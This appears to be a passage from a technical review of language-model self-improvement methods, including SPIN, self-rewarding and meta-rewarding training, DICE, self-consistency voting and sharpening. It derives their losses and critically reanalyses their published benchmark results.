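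One of their prompts is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response starts with a disclaimer that it has no current data, then names buses as the traditional favourite. The starting model's response gives probably made-up figures: 55% drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Training raises the probability of the dataset's response relative to the model's. After one round, the model's response also starts with a disclaimer about lacking recent statistics, and it gives no percentages. This new model then generates the losing responses for the next round.

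### From a two-player game to the DPO loss

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The opponent is the previous version, $\pi_t$, which writes responses. The main player gives every response a score $f(x,y)$, which should be high for the dataset's response $y$ and low for the opponent's response $y'$. Training the main player means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

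where $\ell$ falls as the gap between the scores grows. The simplest choice, $\ell(t) = -t$, just maximises the average gap, but then the scores can grow without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore use the logistic loss, $\ell(t) = -\log\sigma(t)$, which is also the usual loss for reward models.

The opponent then has to improve. The ideal new opponent writes responses that score highly under $f$ while staying close to the old one:

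$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward, $\pi_t$ as the reference model and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ that weighted the likelihood term in the previous section.) As in the derivation of DPO, the solution is $\pi_t$ reweighted by $e^{f/\lambda}$. Chen and colleagues only allow scores of the form $f = \lambda \log \pi_\theta/\pi_t$, for which the solution is simply the language model $\pi_\theta$. Putting this score into the main player's loss gives

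$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right)\right]$$

So training the main player also produces the next opponent, and all that remains is to copy the weights.

This is the DPO loss, with the reference model reset every round. NVIDIA's training toolkit, described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), uses the same loss for DPO and SPIN. But Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, because DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, while SPIN assumes nothing about preferences and also works with other losses. In practice, the main difference is what the implicit reward measures. In DPO it estimates how much a judge likes a response, and in SPIN how much more likely the response is to come from the dataset than from the model.

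### Where the process stops

Take two possible responses to a prompt, $a$ and $b$. If $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from, $a$ is the winner and $b$ the loser with probability $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$. The reverse happens with probability $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the log of the ratio of these two probabilities. The best score is therefore $\log p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$, plus a constant that doesn't matter. Setting this equal to $\lambda \log \pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$ gives the update that Chen and colleagues prove:

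$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose the dataset gives the first of two responses 80% of the time and the model gives each half of the time. Among pairs where the two responses differ, the first wins four times as often as the second. With $\lambda = 2$, the update multiplies the model's odds on the first response by the square root of this ratio, so they go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.667. The updated model writes the first response more often, so in the next round that response also loses more often and wins only twice as often as the second. The odds grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the probability reaches 0.739. It then rises to 0.771 and 0.786, approaching 0.8 in ever smaller steps.

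The probability of the first response never passes 0.8. If the first response is right and the second wrong, the finished model is still wrong a fifth of the time, because it matches the dataset. Training against a reward model that scored the first response higher would keep raising that response's probability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits performance, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, likewise describes SPIN as recovering a demonstration-level policy.

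The name "self-play" can therefore mislead. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won each game, whereas SPIN always treats the dataset's response as the winner, even when the model has written a better one.

Their other main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. If the model already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, leaving its weights unchanged minimises the loss for any $\lambda$. If it doesn't, changing the weights would lower the loss for at least one $\lambda$. The first claim follows from symmetry. When $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, and swapping the order turns a margin of $m$ into $-m$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ is at least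 $\ell(0)$, the loss when the weights don't change.

The theorem identifies where training can stop, but doesn't guarantee that training gets there. In the example, each exact update multiplies the distance to the target, measured in log-odds, by $1 - 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$ the distance halves, and with $\lambda = 1$ the model reaches the target in one round. Below $\lambda = 0.5$ it overshoots by more each time. Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1, at which the exact update would take the first response's probability from 0.5 to 0.999999 and then to almost zero. Their training showed no such swings, presumably because a real training round stops far short of the exact minimum, so the formula is a poor guide to the speed of training, though it does indicate the direction.

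### The original experiments

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. They sampled 50,000 of those dialogues and kept only the first exchange of each. The model wrote one response per prompt, and they trained it on the resulting pairs for two epochs (passes through the data). From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs, doubling the training set to 100,000.

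They tested mainly on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows this average, three of its components and MT-Bench. They give no MT-Bench score for the last round.

| Model | Leaderboard average | Gain | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
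| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | |

GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (resistance to common misconceptions) account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. This makes sense if SPIN mostly changes the model's way of answering rather than its knowledge.

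The gains shrink every round, as in the example with two responses. But Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both changes make the model move less, so the final gain of 0.19 is weak evidence that the model had reached its ceiling.

The DPO model in the last row started from the same SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN overtook it in the second round without any preference labels. However, the leaderboard isn't the natural test for DPO on chat preferences, and there are no AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard scores for either model. The labels also still helped after SPIN, since running DPO on those pairs after the fourth round raised the average to 64.05, with a gain of about five points on TruthfulQA.

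Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether SPIN is just extra training. One more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23. When they trained for more epochs on the first round's pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and the model never matched the second round's model. They conclude that fresh responses are necessary. However, the second round had twice as many pairs, so it offered more variety as well as newer losing answers.

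Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, repeated the comparison of epochs and rounds with a related method that doesn't keep old pairs, and the new round again did better. But in another of their experiments, more samples from the old model helped nearly as much as one new set from the updated model. With one losing response per prompt, the average over ten benchmarks was 50.18 after one round and 51.48 after two. With three losing responses per prompt, all from the starting model, the average was 51.25 after one round, for about the same total training time as the two rounds.

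### The "human" responses came from OpenAI models

Chen and colleagues write that the dialogues in UltraChat, the source of SPIN's winning responses, came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs. Yet they repeatedly call these responses human and say that SPIN needs no help from stronger models. SPIN didn't use GPT-4's judgements, but it trained the model to imitate text from a stronger model in the GPT family. The comparison with DPO is therefore between two kinds of help from OpenAI's models, and the quality of OpenAI's 2023 responses limits how well SPIN can do in these experiments.

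This changes how to read the Southampton example, because a disclaimer about having no access to current data is a chatbot's habit that few people share. The model also learned the habit imperfectly. Its third-round answer about economic growth in Horsham includes a disclaimer about lacking the latest data, but then gives growth forecasts to a decimal place and attributes them to a 2019 PwC report. UltraChat's response only suggests where to look for the data.

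SPIN can still be useful, since an old dataset of good responses is cheap and SPIN extracts more from it. But the experiments don't show how it performs with real human demonstrations. People's writing differs from a model's in many superficial ways, such as typos and sentence length, and the loss rewards any difference that separates the two sources, whether or not it makes a response better.

### When SPIN is the same as SFT

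SPIN and SFT have the same target, since both losses are lowest when the model reproduces the dataset's distribution. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that one variant also takes the same steps. It uses the linear loss $\ell(t) = -t$ and draws the losing responses from the current policy at every update. Ignoring the constant $\lambda$, its expected gradient is

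$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x)\big]$$

The first term is the SFT gradient, and the second is always zero:

$$\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y'|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y'|x) \;=\; \sum_{y'} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y'|x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y'|x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

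If training lowers the probability of every response in proportion to how often the model gives it, the probabilities don't change, because they must still add up to 1. Swamy and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning in which every response gets the same reward. So in this variant, generating losing responses takes computation but on average has no benefit.

SPIN in practice is different, though less so than one might expect. At the first update of the first round, the policy equals $\pi_t$, so the losing responses come from the current policy. Every margin is zero, so the logistic loss gives every pair the same weight. The expected gradient is then the SFT gradient times $\lambda/2$, and the two methods differ only after that update.

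The main reason is that the losing responses go out of date. (In Chen and colleagues' later rounds, half of them are out of date from the start because they come from the previous round's pairs.) In the first round of the example, let $p$ be the model's current probability for the first response. SFT pushes that response's log-odds up in proportion to $0.8 - p$, which falls to zero at the target. The losing responses still come from the old 50:50 model, and lowering their probability adds a push away from that model, proportional to $p - 0.5$, which SFT lacks. With a linear loss, the two pushes add up to 0.3 however far the model has moved, so training would carry the first response's probability past 0.8 and towards certainty.

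The logistic loss limits this by giving less weight to pairs that the model already separates well. It also focuses training on pairs where the dataset's response and the model's are hard to tell apart, whereas SFT weights every demonstration equally. Finally, the cancellation in the proof is an average over many samples, so with one stored response per prompt, reused for two epochs, the push against that response doesn't cancel.

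The theorem shows that any advantage of practical SPIN over SFT must come from these departures, because self-generated losers add nothing by themselves in the idealised case. It doesn't show that practical SPIN is SFT, and experiments are needed to determine whether the departures help.

### Reruns and repairs

Later papers have rerun SPIN as a baseline for their own improvements, and their results are less favourable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and tested them on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Averaging their scores over the four tests gives:

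| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, 3 rounds | Li and colleagues' method, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN ended within 0.2 points of SFT every time. Qwen3-14B, the strongest of the three, gained little from any method, perhaps because it had little left to learn from UltraChat.

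In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested SPIN on the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues used, with 50,000 UltraChat examples and ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. SFT reached 40.65 on the same number of examples and 42.01 on all 200,000. So SPIN improved the model, but again by about as much as SFT. On Mistral-7B, *SPACE* reports an average of 48.42 before training and between 47.82 and 49.33 over five rounds of SPIN.

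These results also contradict the claim that further SFT is useless for the Zephyr model, although the benchmarks differ. Much of the gain from SFT was on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The starting model scored only 2.76% on IFEval, which suggests that it had trouble with the test's format, a problem that almost any further training might fix.

The reruns also have weaknesses. The two papers by Wang and colleagues come from one group at Nanjing University and Alibaba. All three papers propose a rival method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as much as their own method. Still, in all three, SPIN's gains are smaller than first reported and may not last.

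Both papers from the Nanjing group attribute the instability to the loss. They argue that if the model's response is identical to the dataset's, the margin is zero whatever the policy does, so every policy gets the same loss and the model learns nothing from the pair. This is true, but two long responses are almost never identical. When only the distributions match, the best policy is still the current one, by the symmetry argument above. Noise is a more likely problem. Once the model writes as well as the dataset, either response is equally likely to be better, but the loss still treats the dataset's as the winner, and repeated training fits that noise. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about prompts where the model's response is at least as good as the demonstration.

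The reruns also showed that SPIN shares a problem with DPO, in which the winning responses become less likely during training. This is a serious fault in a method meant to imitate the dataset. In the *SPACE* experiments, the implicit reward of the dataset's responses fell under SPIN, and the margin grew only because the reward of the model's own responses fell faster. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, nearly half of the pairs had a higher reward for the dataset's response but a higher probability for the model's own.

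*SPACE* deals with it by judging each response separately. With $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_t(y|x)$ and equal numbers of both kinds of response, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h(y)) + \log \sigma(-h(y'))\big]$$

Unlike in SPIN, a drop in $h(y)$ always increases the loss, so training directly raises $h(y)$ for the dataset's response. Mistral-7B's average rose in each of five rounds, to 52.43.

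*Triplets Better Than Pairs* instead removes the reference model, so the reward is just the log-probability. It also adds a second comparison, in which the current model's response should score higher than one from the original model. This still gives a signal when the first comparison no longer does. The Zephyr model reached 43.47 after five rounds, versus 41.79 without the second comparison.

Li and colleagues treat SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, an approach already used in robotics. A reward function is trained to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is then trained to earn that reward. They point out that SPIN doesn't limit the size of the reward. In their runs, the gradient fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001. Their version pulls the rewards of demonstrations towards a fixed maximum and those of the model's responses towards a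 fixed minimum, which kept the gradient between about 10 and 100.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) applies SPIN's loss to image generators, with images from the dataset as the winners. All of these versions keep a fixed set of demonstrations as the target, so they can make imitation steadier or more efficient, but the demonstrations still limit how good the model can get. Going beyond that limit requires some way to recognise when the model's own response is better than the demonstration.

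## Self-rewarding training: the model as its own judge

In self-rewarding training, the language model judges which of its own responses is better, and the rest of the method is the same as iterative DPO. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced it in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They argued that in ordinary RLHF the reward model stays frozen while the policy improves, so the reward model's quality limits how good the policy can get. If the policy is also the judge, its judgements might improve along with its responses.

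### The procedure

The model first has to learn both to answer prompts and to judge answers. Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and took seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human-written, human-ranked responses. They used 3,200 prompts with top-ranked responses to teach answering. Open Assistant has no examples of judging in the form they needed, a written evaluation ending in a score, so they had to create them. They fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 responses, had it write evaluations, and kept those whose scores matched the human ranking of the responses, which left 1,630 examples. SFT on both sets produced the first model, $M_1$, which had not yet trained on any judgements of its own responses.

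Each self-rewarding round then has five steps:

1. Write new prompts in the style of the seed data. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, did this.
2. Sample four responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the same model score each response out of 5, three times, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if they tie.
5. Run DPO on the pairs to get the next model.

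The judging prompt adds one point if a response is relevant, a second if it covers a substantial part of the question, a third if it answers the basics usefully, a fourth if it is clear, comprehensive and written as an AI assistant would answer, and a fifth if it is of expert quality with nothing superfluous. The prompt's wording greatly affects how well the scores match human rankings. Before training on any judging examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this additive prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked for one of them. The scores from that second prompt also had a slight negative correlation with human rankings.

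### Results for Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues ran two self-rewarding rounds after the seed training:

| | $M_1$ (seed data only) | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Mean response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
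| GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The win rate of 20.44% put $M_3$ above Claude 2 (17.2%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.8%) on the leaderboard of the time, which made the paper famous. But it is a raw win rate, and $M_3$'s responses are 2.3 times as long as $M_1$'s. Dubois and colleagues nearly tripled one GPT-4 model's raw win rate just by asking it to be wordy. Much of the doubling in the table could therefore come from length rather than quality, and no one can separate the two using the published numbers. The judging prompt may have encouraged longer responses, since its fourth point rewards comprehensive answers.

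A human evaluation supports the GPT-4 scores but isn't conclusive. The authors compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and three of them voted on each pair. They preferred the later models to the SFT baseline by growing margins. However, the sample is small, and the length of the responses could still have influenced the votes.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* by controlling for length. They applied self-rewarding training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and chose the preference pairs so that winners would not be systematically longer. Responses stayed at around 2,000 characters for four rounds, and the length-controlled win rate still rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. So self-rewarding training can raise a model's win rate with a GPT-4 judge by more than length alone explains, at least for a model that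 has already had extensive chat training.

There is weaker evidence that the judge improves along with the policy. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 3.0 points over the two rounds of self-rewarding, after training on human-ranked judging examples had already raised it by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The later rise is a little surprising because the self-generated pairs contain no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is one more kind of instruction, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. When they left out the judging examples, the model gave most responses a 4 or failed to produce a valid score, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The resulting models improved on the SFT baseline but ended far behind those trained with the judging examples.

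Mathematics gained little from self-rewarding training. On MT-Bench, the average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.6 points, and accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.5% to 31.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to the seed prompts, which contain few reasoning problems, and conclude that their training mainly helps the model use its existing knowledge.

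They also tried training without the losing responses, adding 11,254 responses with a perfect self-assigned score to the SFT data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, so the gains from preference training evidently came from the contrast between good and bad responses.

Although the labels come from the model, the experiment also relied on people and other models. People ranked the responses used to build the judging examples, Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when training should stop.

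### Training the judge as well

If further progress depends on better judging, it makes sense to train that skill directly. Wu and colleagues add a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements. In each round, the model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every response 11 times. The average scores determine ordinary preference pairs for the answering role. Pairs for the judging role come from the response whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The model compares the judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the outcomes gives each judgement a rating. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair together.

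Length control treats responses with nearly equal scores as tied and uses length to choose among them. Suppose the best response scores 4.8, the worst scores 2.8, and the tolerance is 10% of that range. The shortest response scoring above 4.6 becomes the winner, and the longest scoring below 3.0 becomes the loser.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Both methods start from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. Its win rate was 22.9% before that training and 25.5% after.

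| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with uncertainty of about two points either way.

Wu and colleagues credit the better judge, but their measurements only weakly support this. They trained the judge in only the first two rounds because the meta-judge had developed a strong bias towards higher scores. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, which leaves little room to tell good responses apart. Most of the advantage over plain self-rewarding appeared in round 4, two rounds after judge training had stopped. On 170 pairs of responses from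 the starting model, the final meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the final self-rewarding judge 53.0%, a difference not much larger than the sampling error. When each judge instead picked the best and worst of seven responses, the two agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often (64.5% and 64.4%).

The judge was only slightly better than a coin toss on random pairs, and right about two thirds of the time when comparing the responses it scored highest and lowest, but this was enough to raise the win rate by ten points or more. It also beat an outside reward model with 34 billion parameters, which reached a win rate of 24.6% after one round, perhaps because that reward model favoured long responses.

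### The implicit reward as the label

The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model can serve as a second judge, one that needs no judging prompt. Scoring a response requires only its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) uses this score to label new responses in a method called DICE.

DICE starts from a DPO-trained model and samples 16 responses per prompt. It subtracts $\alpha$ times the response's length from each implicit reward, with $\alpha$ chosen so that preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average. Without this correction, preferred responses were 1,031 characters longer. DICE then trains with DPO on equal shares of new pairs and old pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the original DPO run. The current policy becomes the reference for the next round.

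The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds were:

| | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (after DPO) | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| More DPO on the old pairs | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Model judges by prompt, as in self-rewarding | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 20.7 | 27.6 |

The prompted judge in this comparison had no special judging examples, so it is weaker than Yuan and colleagues' version. Chen, Liu and colleagues also chose $\beta$ by its performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself, although they did so for every method in the table. Most of DICE's gain depends on the length correction. In the first round with Zephyr, removing the correction lowered the win rate from 19.0% to 15.9% with the old pairs and from 18.9% to 13.3% without them.

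On 500 pairs of the model's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same dataset and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons.

It may seem odd that a policy can learn from a reward it has already been trained on. The formula for the optimal policy explains how. Call the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and the DPO-trained model $\pi_0$. If the next round used the implicit reward with the same $\beta$ and reached its optimum, the result would be

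$$\pi_1(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\log \pi_0(y|x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)} \;=\; \frac{\pi_0(y|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

Apart from normalisation, a response that the original DPO run made three times as likely as under the SFT model would now be nine times as likely. The new implicit reward, which compares $\pi_1$ with $\pi_0$, equals the old one up to a constant, so the next round would take the same step again. In this ideal case, DICE amounts to lowering the KL penalty of the first DPO run. It pushes the policy further in the direction the original labels set, without adding information about what people prefer. In practice, the fresh samples should also help, because the first run trained the policy only on other models' responses.

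### Agreement among sampled answers

A prompted judge is weakest in mathematics, where it has to notice a single wrong step. But many mathematical problems have a short final answer, which allows a simpler test. If a model attempts a problem eight times and gets the same answer five times, that answer is probably right, because random mistakes seldom agree. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of voting, which others had used at inference time, into preference labels.

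Suppose five of eight solutions end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36. A random solution from the group of five becomes the winner, and the solution ending in 36 the loser. The pair's weight in the loss is the difference in votes divided by the number of solutions, $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$, so a narrow majority counts for less than a clear one. Problems without a sufficient majority are dropped from training. The loss is DPO plus the likelihood term on the winner, as in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which uses correct answers for its labels. That makes it easy to see what the missing answers cost. The table shows accuracy after two rounds (one for the reward model on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles):

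| | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 3 8B) | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Labels from a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| SFT on majority answers | 56.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Labels from votes | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Labels from correct answers | 64.3 | 20.3 | |

Votes worked almost as well as the correct answers. They also beat the reward model everywhere, even though its training data included GSM8K and MATH problems.

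The method still uses some outside labels. For GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues used correct answers on a held-out set to choose checkpoints and the size of the required majority. The size of the majority affected accuracy on MATH. Requiring half of the votes left 1,800 pairs in which winners were right 57 percentage points more often than losers, and gave 17.4% accuracy after one round. With a requirement of 10%, that margin fell to 18 points and accuracy to 15.4%. At 70%, the preference labels were more accurate than at 50%, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy was only 14.8%. ZebraLogic had no training set, so the model trained on the test puzzles without their solutions. Voting also requires a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so the method can't be applied directly to essays or advice.

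### Judging each step

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, keep the prompted judge but give it an easier task. The model writes a solution one step at a time. At each point it proposes six possible next steps, compares them in pairs, and adds the one that wins the most comparisons to the solution. The best and worst steps also become a preference pair for DPO, with the problem and the earlier steps as context. A test with GPT-4o gives some support for using comparisons instead of scores. GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons of steps had an agreement of 0.88 with human judgements, while its scores for whole solutions had an agreement of only 0.32.

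After seed training and three rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks had risen from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the 72B version's from 55.9% to 60.6%. With self-rewarding on whole solutions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, but the 72B model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

The averages are less reliable than they look, because they weight all six benchmarks equally and two are very small. Judging by the score increments, AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40. For the 72B model, three more correct answers on AIME and five on AMC account for about four fifths of the gain in its average. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, accuracy rose by one point for the 72B model and by 3.8 points for the 7B model. The 7B model's gain on MATH is the most reliable result in the paper. The judge's accuracy on held-out step comparisons didn't improve during the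 rounds, staying at around 92% for the 7B model and 95% for the 72B model.

The seed data also raised the two models' averages more than the self-rewarding did, adding 15 and 7 points before the first round. OpenAI's o1 model split the example solutions into steps and wrote the seed judgements, and a reward model trained on human-labelled steps filtered those judgements.

### The generation-verification gap

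In all of these methods, a model improves by learning from labels it could have produced before training. The usual explanation is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this difference measurable.

Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of a model $f$'s responses, for example the share that are correct. A verifier $g$ gives each response a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", and reweighting the model's responses in this way gives a new distribution $f[w_g]$. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

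$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, as a verifier, keeps 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It then keeps half of all its answers, and 64% of those are correct, so the gap is 24 points. If it kept the same share of correct and wrong answers, the gap would be zero, however many it discarded.

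To improve, the model needs a positive gap and responses that vary in quality, since filtering identical answers gains nothing. Training must also reproduce the filtered distribution. If the training error is at most $\varepsilon$, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for base models from several families, using 128 responses per question. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less on mathematics with nearly every verification method, so they could gain little from judging their own responses. With a suitable method, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model generated responses and another verified them, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

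The size of the gap depends on the task as much as on the model. On factual questions from Natural Questions, the gap was below one point at every model size. A model that doesn't know who won a race can't check the answer either. This fits Yuan and colleagues' results, where factual recall didn't improve. Checking a small Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in, yet only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while versions up to 7B had gaps around zero, so a task that is easy to verify in principle can still be hard for a particular model to verify. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K, the gap closed almost completely within two or three rounds.

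They also give a reason to be careful with large gains on base models. After one round, some of their models improved by more than the gap predicted, because fine-tuning had taught them the answer format the test expected. The same may apply to Prasad and colleagues' GSM8K results. Voting over eight solutions raised the starting model's accuracy from 41.2% to 51.8%, and one round of SFT on the majority answers reached a similar 53.5%. One round of preference training on the votes reached 61.0%. Some of the extra gain may come from better reasoning, but some could come from learning the format.

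### Sharpening

Self-training cannot give a model information that is absent from both its weights and its training data, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can make existing knowledge easier to reach. They call this process sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly. Their theory uses a simple rating, the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

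A model's most likely response can be hard to find, even though the model assigns a probability to every response. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. After A, four tokens are equally likely, so each complete response starting with A has a probability of 15%. After B, one token has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and ends at a 15% response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely long response is intractable in the worst case.

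Training can do this search in advance. If the reward is $\log \pi_{\text{base}}$ and the reference model is also $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales. In the example, the best response's probability rises from 36% to 59%, and B becomes the more likely first token. Greedy decoding now produces that response, as it does any response with probability above one half.

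The number of samples needed depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure by the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*|x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. Here it is about 3. If the model gave $y^*$ one time in a million, it would be a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this measure. SFT on the most likely of many samples essentially matches this lower bound. A DPO-style version needs only two responses per prompt, but it also needs a clear margin between the best response and the runner-up. With deliberate exploration, it can sometimes work without good coverage.

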